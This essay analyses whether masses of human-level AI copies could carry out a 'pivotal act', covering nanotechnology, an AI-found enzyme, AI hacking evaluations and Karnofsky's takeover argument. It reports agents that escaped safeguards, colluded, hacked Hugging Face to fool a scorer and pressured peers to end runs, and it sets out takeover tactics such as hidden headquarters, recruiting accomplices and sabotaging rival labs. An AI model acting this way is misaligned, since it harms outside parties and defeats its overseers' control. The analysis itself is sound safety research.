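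Designing a function that doesn't exist in nature is harder. Directed evolution improves an enzyme by repeatedly mutating it and keeping the best variants, but *Teaching AI to Invent Enzymes Nature Never Imagined* notes that it needs a starting protein with at least a little of the desired activity. A large workforce could be very efficient at this process and still lack a protein to start from.

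### Whether such machines can exist

More thinking won't help if the machine is physically impossible. We know from living cells that molecular machinery can copy itself. Drexler proposed a different kind, rigid machines that would build hard materials such as diamond by pressing reactive molecules into place.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that this couldn't work. He said the fingers of an arm made of atoms would be too thick to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that enzymes already hold molecules in position while they react. In a 2003 exchange in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't make most of the materials Drexler had in mind. Drexler said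 his machines wouldn't need water. The two men mostly argued about different machines, and no experiment settled the matter.

A later essay, *grey goo is unlikely*, mentions the complaint that Smalley had made up an unworkable approach to argue against it. The essay reviews the claimed advantages of nanobots over living cells. It argues that tiny machines can't maintain large temperature differences, because heat leaks away too fast at that scale. If so, a single machine couldn't melt anything, and a great many would have to heat a chip together. It also argues that machines containing rare elements would have trouble multiplying outdoors, where even algae and bacteria often run short of iron. Such shortages would also end the sixty days of doubling early.

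titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked into how far research on building with diamond had got and what had held it up. The author simulates nanoscale materials professionally, though without specializing in this field, and consulted Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham about the experiments. When critics objected that the essay didn't resolve the larger disagreement about AI, titotal replied that it had only investigated one method, which Yudkowsky himself had proposed.

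Few laboratories have worked on machines like Drexler's, so slow progress may mean that the machines are impossible or that hardly anyone has tried to build them. AI copies could test the second explanation by working through the neglected theory and proposing the experiments most likely to show whether the machines are possible. This would be useful even if they turned out to be impossible.

### Who discovered the enzyme?

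Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that Claude had found an enzyme system biologists had missed, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that became the basis of modern gene editing, and biologists first noticed it as an odd set of repeats in bacterial DNA.

About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* adds that they narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One agent noticed a row of short repeats beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. One gene was for a reverse transcriptase and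 the other for an unknown protein. Human scientists then made the system in Anthropic's laboratory and confirmed that the repeats produce short RNAs. Nobody knows yet what the system does, although Financial Express' headline calls it a gene-editing tool, and other scientists haven't reviewed the results.

If all 950 agents worked throughout, they put in about 20,000 hours, or ten years of one person's working time. Anthropic thinks an expert would have needed weeks or months. Agent hours and human hours aren't equivalent, but the comparison suggests that splitting up the search made it faster but took much more work in total.

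Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, soon questioned the announcement. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports his statement that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. According to *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, he says that his team has studied the system for four years without publishing its findings, and has used Anthropic's models regularly for the last three. He asks whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or was partly steered by his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knows of no published work describing the system, that it didn't train Claude on users' input, and that its biologists can't see records of that input.

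The two accounts agree more than they seem to. Mestre's findings are unpublished, so Anthropic could honestly have been unaware of any earlier description. The accounts differ over whether anything from his team's sessions reached the model, which outsiders can't check. Earlier public studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* says that Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the repeats and the extra protein as part of a larger system.

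Someone could give the same databases and instructions to another company's model that the Copenhagen team had never used. If it also picked out the repeats, the clue was probably in the public data. That still wouldn't show how much of the work Claude had done, because much of it remains. Outsiders can't tell what the Copenhagen team spent four years on, but if it was mostly experiments to learn what the system does, the agents have finished only the quick part.

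The finding is also a poor guide to nanotechnology, because the agents searched a database for a machine that evolution had already built and tested. The designers of a GPU-melting nanosystem would have no such database.

### An AI that is good at only one thing

The ceiling premise limits how well the copies think, but they could still use a tool that beats every human at one task, as AlphaFold does. An AI that was superhuman at designing nanosystems and ordinary at everything else might be enough for the pivotal act, and much less dangerous than a general superintelligence. A comment appearing with *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* on the Effective Altruism Forum defends a version of this idea, in which people hide most facts about the physical world and human biology from a narrow AI and use only the answers they can verify or test.

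Ngo gave a reason to think an AI could be narrow. He argued that evolution adapted human brains very little for science compared with how much it adapted them for gaining power over other people, so an AI as good at science as Einstein should be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. He imagined an AI that analyzes experiments brilliantly for a few days and then loses track of what it's doing because it wasn't trained to remember for longer.

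Yudkowsky accepted that there was some truth in this but thought people overestimate how far it goes. A system trained to drive red cars, he said, can also drive blue ones because the skill is the same. Systems can also exceed limits set during training. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained to use about 380 tokens of text at a time, could handle about 4,000. An AI that can form new concepts in an unfamiliar science has a very general skill, and he asked of such a system, "why is it not also noticing that the world contains humans?"

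AlphaFold shows that a superhuman tool can be narrow when people can define the task precisely and supply the data. Designing nanosystems also involves planning experiments, which looks much more like general ability. In the binder campaign, a general-purpose model planned the work and operated the specialist tools. A project could put human-level copies in that role. This would avoid superintelligence, but the project would have to trust a million general-purpose AIs.

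Using only answers that people can test would help with most molecules, but less with a self-replicating machine. Tests in a sealed chamber could show whether the machine copies itself and destroys chips, but people would learn whether it damages anything else only after releasing it.

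## Disabling rival AI projects by hacking

A project that can't melt its rivals' chips could try to hack the computers that use them. Its AI copies would sabotage other AI projects so that none reached superintelligence first. They could do nearly all of this work on computers, without laboratories or new machines, and an attempt might take minutes or hours instead of a week.

Hacking seems to depend on labor more than any other candidate pivotal act. Modern software is enormous, so thousands of copies can each search a different program for flaws without talking much. A copy that finds a flaw can usually test whether it works by trying it, so wrong guesses waste little time, as with proofs in Lean. The work also rarely needs an idea that no human could have, since human hackers and security researchers regularly find serious flaws.

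### How far one copy gets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

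AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. With so few attempts, two equally good versions of Mythos Preview would show a gap as large as the one between the older and newer versions, in the newer one's favour, about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial plant, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the older one had never done, so the improvement is probably real.

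Running several copies is useful when a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one copy succeeds is 83% with five copies and 97% with ten.

AISI also found that models do better with larger token budgets. On the network simulation, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt, the most AISI allowed. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper that compares seven models, reports that each tenfold increase in tokens brings roughly the same gain, with no sign of a plateau.

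AISI reports that models solved around 8% of its shorter hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and that some of these tasks needed 50 million. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, concludes that tests with small token budgets underestimate what recent models can do.

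Most of this evidence is about longer attempts, not more copies. The returns also shrink quickly. If the pattern held that far, a millionfold increase in tokens would bring only six times the gain of a tenfold increase.

AISI notes that in the simulations, the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

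### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

The largest known case of AI copies acting together happened by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main account of how they worked together. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote it after six days at OpenAI.

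OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some of their 898 tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but its safeguards failed. About 1,200 agents found a shared place to leave messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

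Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would check their records and reject answers they hadn't earned. More than a thousand copies spent most of their effort over the next few days looking for a way to fool the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer never checked the records, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

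### Who led and who did the work

An agent with an unusually large budget joined later and became the main organizer. When it introduced itself, the agent that had started the message board, which was working on the same task, shared its notes. The organizer divided the problem of fooling the scorer into several approaches and gave other agents hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed its work on, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received assignments that traced back to it.

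Different agents led the attack on Hugging Face at different stages. One agent made the first two breakthroughs, on 10 July and early on 11 July, and posted both for the others. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. That afternoon another agent was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's computers, and it went on to coordinate the rest. Agents specialized in parts of the attack, which they called "lanes". OpenAI says they got from one compromised machine to administrator access across several groups of computers in less than 13 hours.

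Agents often did the same work twice. The main organizer complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Two agents independently had the idea of a personal mailbox, about five hours apart, and nobody wrote to the first mailbox. Several agents repeated a break-in that another agent had already carried out. Some of this repetition was useful, since hundreds of agents dropped their other work only after a second agent confirmed the discovery of 11 July.

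The agents also made rules to avoid interfering with each other. An agent could own a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. When the owner of a missing file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. In another case, an agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky action before taking it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, though at least one seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

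### What the numbers added

METR thinks the group reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even in a very long run. The clearest examples are experiments that put the experimenter's own task at risk. An agent stops running once it submits an answer, so it can't learn how the scorer treated that answer. In a group, an agent that had nearly used up its budget could submit and let the others see what happened. Recruiters looked for such agents and sometimes put heavy pressure on them. One agent with plenty of budget left hesitated to end its run for the team, then agreed after others urged it to.

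It is less clear how much the number of agents contributed to the break-in. A few agents made the decisive discoveries, but having hundreds searching made it more likely that one would succeed, and the rest could then use the discovery within hours. But nobody has tested how far one agent would get with the whole group's budget. METR also says it's difficult to know how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. By 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer.

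METR relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were each millions of tokens long. It warns that the copies made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and may have made the collaboration look more impressive than it was.

Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the attacking agents stopped running all at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. Activity dropped sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Copies working for a project that wanted the attack to succeed would have had more secure computers to run on.

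According to METR, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help their peers. A project that used a million such agents to hack its rivals would have good reason to worry that they might take other unauthorized actions to help each other.

### The price of a failed attempt

AISI's simulations and ExploitGym both let an agent fail as often as it likes. Against a real company, each failure may alert somebody who can end the attack. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, gets the attacker caught and shut out with probability c, and otherwise changes nothing. If the copies try one after another for as long as it takes, then

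chance of success = s / (s + c)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 4% chance of getting the attackers caught, they succeed before being caught 20% of the time, whether they have a hundred copies or a million. To improve those odds, they need attempts that are more likely to work or harder to detect, and both depend on how capable the copies are.

Having many copies helps again if the defenders react slowly. If 300 copies each have a 1% chance of success and all try before anybody responds, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Hugging Face's defenders were slow by this standard, since they locked the agents out more than a day after the agents first ran commands on its computers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, from which the company later reconstructed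 more than 17,000 recorded events. People take a long time to read that many events, but copies working for the defenders could do it almost at once, so the attackers' advantage may not last.

### Defenders can run copies too

Under the ceiling premise, the copies defending a system can be as good as the ones attacking it. The rivals a project most needs to stop are AI companies and governments, which have more chips than almost anyone else and can assign many copies to defence. Since the attack, OpenAI has used its own models to look for weak points in its important systems, and it advises other organizations to keep AI agents constantly testing theirs.

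The usual argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, the attackers' copies can find 90% of them, and the defenders find and fix 90% first. If the two searches are independent, the attackers still have about nine flaws to use. The defenders would have to fix about 99% to leave the attackers with about one.

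But if both sides used similar models, their searches would overlap, and the defenders would already have fixed most of the flaws that the attackers found. Correlated errors, which make a large group of copies less useful for research, would make defence easier here. The defenders can also read their own source code and test it without setting off alarms.

However, defenders have to install their fixes, and an organization may run thousands of programs that other companies wrote. Staff also put off updates that might interrupt their work. In 2026 many organizations are still badly protected, and a project that attacked early might have a large advantage. But it would have to stop every serious rival. If it had a 90% chance of stopping each of five projects, and the outcomes were independent, it would stop all five only 59% of the time. Copies could attack all five at once, but they would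 miss any project they didn't know about.

### Rebuilding

Sabotage by hacking usually leaves the chips and the researchers unharmed, so the victims can start again. OpenAI's agents compromised some of the company's own systems, as well as others. Within hours of discovering this, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began rebuilding the affected group of computers from scratch. Cleaning up can be harder than it looks, though. The day before, agents running on a different internal model had found material left behind by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

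How much delay sabotage causes depends on how long each recovery takes and how often the attackers get back in. Suppose a rival needs T weeks of working time to build its system, each successful attack costs it R weeks of recovery, and it gets A weeks of work done between attacks. If it loses no finished work, the project takes

total time = T × (1 + R/A)

For a rival that needs a year of working time, the totals are as follows.

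| Weeks of work between attacks | 2 weeks to recover | 12 weeks to recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 156 weeks | 676 weeks |
| 4 | 78 weeks | 208 weeks |
| 26 | 56 weeks | 76 weeks |

Copies are well suited to a years-long hacking campaign because they don't get tired and can watch every target at once. If they could break in every week, they could hold a rival back for a long time. But the rival would learn what to fix from each attack, so successful attacks would probably become less frequent. An attack every six months that takes two weeks to repair would delay a one-year project by only a month.

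The sabotage would be pivotal only if the leading project had a plan for using the time it gained. It might also shorten that time, since a government that discovered an attack on its AI program could retaliate, or treat the program as a military emergency and spend far more on it. The victim could also blame the wrong country. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

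### Targets that aren't connected

A rival could also train its models on computers with no link to the outside world and keep spare copies in a vault. This would make it harder for researchers to move code and data in and out, but a government that feared sabotage would probably accept the inconvenience.

Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, shows that even isolated computers can be hacked. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems weren't connected to the internet. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel. Human experts carried out the attack, but they needed long preparation and a way to get the program inside. Iran replaced about a thousand centrifuges within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

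A million copies could do the preparation much faster. But they would need someone else to enter the building, and recruiting or deceiving that person would happen at human speed. Physical time and resources limit this part of the project, much as laboratory work limits the design of nanotechnology.

### What superhuman quality would change

An attacker that thought better than any human would be more likely to succeed at each attempt and less likely to be noticed. Its success rate under the formula s/(s + c) could be higher than any number of human-level copies could reach. It would also find flaws that human-level defenders couldn't see. As long as it was the only such system, it might remove almost all of the defenders' advantage.

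Even this may have a limit. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program has a certain property, and software can check the proof, as Lean does in mathematics. People rarely do this because it takes enormous effort, but copies are good at this kind of work. No attacker, however clever, can find a flaw that a valid proof rules out, though it could still exploit whatever the proof doesn't cover, such as faults in the chips or the people who run the system.

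A superhumanly intelligent AI could also hide the damage, which would make rebuilding less likely. A rival whose models kept turning out slightly worse than expected might blame its own methods and never look for an intruder. Human-level copies could try this too, but other human-level copies would be checking the results, and an unexplained failure in an expensive training run attracts a lot of attention.

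A superintelligence would have a smaller advantage over human-level copies against isolated targets. It might be much better at persuading a guard or an engineer to help, but it would still need an insider's help and have to reach every isolated project. The rivals would also keep their chips and knowledge, so it would have to keep sabotaging them for as long as they kept trying. Human-level copies could supply that much labor too, but they would be much less likely to keep succeeding.

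## Outnumbering humanity with human-level AI

A hacking campaign runs into trouble when it needs somebody to enter a building or when its victims rebuild. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, thinks that enough human-level AIs could get past such obstacles. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AI systems could defeat humanity, meaning kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody, without being any smarter than people.

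Karnofsky leaves aside why AIs would attack people and asks who would win if AIs with roughly human skills worked together against us. He thinks we should worry about them for the same reason we would worry about a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilization over the internet. A hostile takeover is the opposite of a pivotal act, but it requires many of the same abilities. If human-level copies could beat every army on Earth, copies working for a careful project could probably stop a few rival laboratories.

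### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky's estimate of the population relies on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who used comparisons with the human brain to forecast how much computing power a transformative AI would need. He imagines that somebody trains the first human-level AI in about 2036, and that it can do whatever a person working remotely can do. He assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip) and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing power that went into training could then run the system for

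10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 317 million years, which is enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky points out that this is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

These comparisons understate how much work the copies could do, because a copy that never stops works more than four times as many hours a year as a full-time employee. The number of copies also depends on how long training took. If it took a hundred days, the same chips could run more than a billion copies at once. Karnofsky treats this population as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each chip.

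Karnofsky published the estimate in 2022, using forecasts from two years earlier. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and that the training run uses about ten times the computing power she expected to be available in 2036. With her central estimate for running a copy and the same training run, the chips could run only 32 million copies for a year. Karnofsky says her central assumptions taken together would give a larger population than his, presumably because they put human-level AI later, after a much bigger training run.

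One critic calculated that a training run of 10^30 FLOP would cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's yearly output. At those prices, one copy would cost about $31,500 a year to run. If the price of computing halves every two and a half to four years, by 2036 training would cost between $160 billion and $740 billion, and a copy would cost between $500 and $2,300 a year. A reader asked how a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run any copies. Karnofsky answered that the developer could probably raise the same amount again once the system had proved transformative, and that as computing got cheaper, somebody else would soon be able to afford both the training and the copies.

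### What real chips could run

More recent estimates start from the chips that companies own or plan to buy. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated how many people's work OpenAI's chips could do, counting only tasks that AI can already handle. They put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and converted this into workers in two ways. The first used a human thinking speed of about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gives the equivalent of 80 million workers. The second used METR's software tasks, where GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

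Dividing the same computing power by the estimated amount a human brain uses gives only about 100,000 workers. Using Karnofsky's lower estimate of the computing power needed to run each worker gives about 1.2 million. Such large differences between reasonable methods are a good reason to distrust any single figure.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million during 2025. Denain and colleagues had assumed 1.1 million, so their method would give about 11 million workers at the end of that year. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post, estimates only 6.8 million AI workers for the whole world. Its author assumes that each one writes 57.6 million tokens a month, over ten times what a person thinking at normal speed would get through, and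 bases the calculation partly on customer spending, which measures demand more than capacity.

Forecasts for 2027 are higher. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, written to accompany the AI 2027 scenario, projected that a leading company could run about a million copies at fifty times human speed by the end of that year, using 6% of its computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects millions of copies by about 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 50 million inhabitants. He puts their speed at 10 to 100 times human in one passage and hundreds of times human in another.

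| Estimate | Chips counted | Copies | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky | Those that train the first human-level AI, about 2036 | About 300 million for a year | Human |
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's, 2025 | 7 million workers | Counted in human workdays |
| Dean | 6% of a leading company's, end of 2027 | 1 million | 50× |
| Amodei | Those that train a powerful model, about 2027 | Millions | 10–100× |

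Dean's copies are superintelligent and Amodei's are smarter than Nobel Prize winners, so both forecasts break the premise that AI is no smarter than humans. Human-level copies might well need less computing power, though, so the forecasts may be too low for them. Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions also looks more plausible than it did. In 2025 OpenAI's chips for running models could do about 10^25 FLOP a day, so they would have needed about 270 years to do 10^30. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it kept quadrupling every year, OpenAI could do 10^30 FLOP in a year by about 2029, though that growth would soon require most of the world's chips.

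### Copies that take more computing power

All these counts are based on the assumption that running a copy takes far less computing power than training the model. Since late 2024, however, developers have improved their models partly by letting them think longer about each question, which moves some of the computing from training to running. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if a new model needs a hundred times as much computing power to run, its developer can run only 1% as many copies. The developer could instead run the same number of copies at a hundredth of the speed, so copies that would have worked at 10 to 100 times human speed might be no faster than people.

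Ord suggests a rule of thumb that running a model with ten times as much computing power improves its ability about as much as training it with five times as much. If a developer used only a tenth of the training compute Karnofsky assumes, each copy would have to think for longer, using about 27 times as much computing power, to be equally capable. That smaller amount of training compute could run about 1.2 million copies for a year, instead of 317 million.

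The same thing happens with tokens. The next table divides GPT-5's 19 trillion tokens a day by the number a day's work might take.

| Tokens per workday | Where the figure comes from | Workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 240,000 | Human thinking speed | 80 million |
| 800,000 | METR's tasks, low end | 24 million |
| 8 million | METR's tasks, high end | 2.4 million |
| 40 million | AISI's simulated network attack, full budget | 475,000 |

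The last row comes from AISI's limit of 100 million tokens for a 20-hour task. Research that might lead to a pivotal act is probably closer to the bottom rows than the top one, because difficult problems benefit most from long thinking.

If human-level copies cost a hundred times as much to run as Karnofsky estimates, each would cost about $50,000 to $230,000 a year in 2036, as much as many skilled people earn. Ord thinks the first human-level systems may cost more than human workers, which would give researchers some time to study them before they became widespread.

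That period could be short. Developers can train a model that uses little compute to imitate what a more compute-intensive one does after long thought, and then repeat the process. Ord describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. The program played better when it searched through thousands of possible continuations than when it chose moves without searching, so its developers trained it to match the search results without searching, and then ran the search again with the improved version. If the same method works for research, a project's population of copies could start small and grow very quickly on the same chips.

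### Servers, money and machines

AI copies need computers to run, however many there are. Karnofsky acknowledges that people could respond to an uprising by cutting the power, so the AIs would first need a "headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories without interference. They might earn money by trading or inventing things, and pay people to rent servers for them. They might find security holes in their own company's computers and make it look as though they were doing their assigned work. If people already used AI to operate military drones, the copies could defend territory themselves or make a deal with a government to defend it. From this headquarters, they could develop weapons, build robots and infiltrate computers around the world.

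Karnofsky thinks the copies could hide in a fairly small space, possibly underground, or spread out over many sites, but a large population would be hard to hide because its chips would use so much electricity. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP a second. Dean assumes that running a model uses about 40% of that, which is enough for four copies at Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs. Dean projects that the equivalent of an H100 will use 550 watts in 2027, so 317 million copies would need 79 million H100s and about 43 gigawatts, roughly the output of forty large nuclear reactors. He expects the whole world to have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by then. If chips kept becoming more efficient at the rate he projects, the same population would need about 7 gigawatts in 2036, which is still hard to hide. A million copies would need only about 140 megawatts in 2027, about as much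 as one large data center, and could pass for an ordinary business.

The copies also need ways to act on physical things. Amodei considers their lack of bodies the best argument against a takeover, but replies that they could seize existing machines such as self-driving cars, or design and build robots. He also notes that people already do a great deal for people they have never met. His reply is convincing for ordinary tasks, but building a fleet of robots requires factories, parts and workers, and its pace would depend on how fast those could expand. Self-driving cars are no use for installing a chip or guarding a building.

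A project attempting a pivotal act would avoid some of these difficulties. It would already have data centers, a bank account and human employees, and its copies wouldn't need to hide from their own operators. But it would still have to make people in other countries stop what they were doing, so it would need inspectors, soldiers or the cooperation of other governments.

### Recruiting people

Copies without bodies need human help, and AI systems have become very good at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. The three experiments on opinions asked participants how far they agreed with a British policy position, had them discuss it by text message with a person or an AI, and asked again. Participants didn't know which they were talking to. Here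 is how much further agreement moved than after a neutral chat:

| Persuader | Change in agreement (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

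The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, on donations, AI beat canvassers whose firm had collected for the same charity, Save the Children, for years.

The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short and as slowly as the debaters had, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved, largely regardless of whether the claims were true. So an AI that argues only about as well as the best human debaters can be more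 persuasive than any of them by writing faster. This is the clearest evidence so far that speed can make up for limited quality.

A million AI copies could hold a 14-minute conversation, the median length in the opinion experiments, with each of ten million people in under two and a half hours, if all those people were willing to talk. Getting people to talk is much harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour. Outside a paid study, messaging platforms block suspicious accounts, and most people ignore messages from strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness.

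The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, they found no effect of either on new donations. Repeated conversations might sustain a change of opinion, but they would take up even more of people's time.

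Recruiting an accomplice differs from changing somebody's mind about a policy because the copies need only a few people who will do what they ask. They can hold millions of conversations to find the rare person who agrees, but they risk contacting somebody who goes to the police. Suppose one person in 10,000 would knowingly help, and one in 1,000 would report the approach. The formula for hacking attempts, s/(s + c), gives the copies about a 9% chance of finding a helper before anyone reports them, however many people they contact. One report might not matter, since the police often hear about strange messages, but hundreds of similar reports probably would.

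Paying people is simpler than persuading them. Someone who rents office space or installs servers for a company doesn't have to believe in its goals or know that AI copies run it, so money would limit this kind of recruitment more than persuasion would. For people with real power, such as the head of a power grid or a defense minister, trust and access are more likely to be the limit. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI's persuasive advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders people already know, and an official who has listened to the same adviser for ten years is unlikely to switch because of a few persuasive text messages.

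A project could also use persuasion openly, for instance to win support for a treaty limiting AI, but its opponents would have persuasive AI too. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that in such contests the companies that build the models might gain the most influence, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

### Keeping the copies running

The critic who estimated the cost of Karnofsky's training run also doubts that anybody could learn to use hundreds of millions of workers well within a year. A manager who suddenly had a million new employees would need to write job descriptions, set up a hierarchy and keep people from duplicating work, and experiments with teams of AI agents suggest that copies don't avoid these problems. A million drones watching a city might be fairly easy to organize, but even a thousand office workers need careful coordination. The critic allows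 that scientific research may be easier to divide up, that organizations would have years to prepare, and that other AIs could do some of the managing.

The last of these works better for a takeover than for a pivotal act. Hostile copies don't need to keep people informed, but a project has to know what its copies are doing. If it had 5,000 employees and 300 million copies, each employee would be responsible for 60,000 copies.

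The critic also points out that new inventions take a long time to become useful products. A drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, and the first developer of human-level AI might have only six months to two years before others caught up. It could raise money on the strength of its inventions, but patents wouldn't give it military power.

The most obvious defense is to switch off the data centers. Karnofsky replies that the AIs would wait until they had a safe headquarters before doing anything alarming. By then, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack small countries with powerful weapons. He also compares the situation to a civil war, in which there are warning signs but the fighting can start very quickly. One commenter objected that almost everybody would lose from an AI takeover, so people would have a stronger reason to unite against it than the sides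 in a civil war do, but admitted that humanity often fails to cooperate on global problems.

The Hugging Face attack faltered when many of the agents suddenly stopped running, which showed how much depends on who controls the computers. But copies can be split among separate data centers instead of running at one enormous site. Ord notes that this also makes them harder for governments to track.

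The critic also describes a way for the AIs to get a headquarters without secrecy or persuasion. Governments competing over AI might move the research into fortified sites with their own power supplies, to protect it from spies and missiles. If the AIs inside turned against their operators, those defenses would protect the AIs too.

### Rival copies

Karnofsky's comparison of AI with humanity assumes that the AIs are all on one side. If several companies and countries have human-level AI and one AI population misbehaves, the others might be able to stop it. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many stories about dangerous AI. He replies that a balance of power wouldn't help if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to cooperate with each other. He says there is no clear answer to why they would cooperate, but that cooperation is reasonably likely if developers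 built them by very similar methods.

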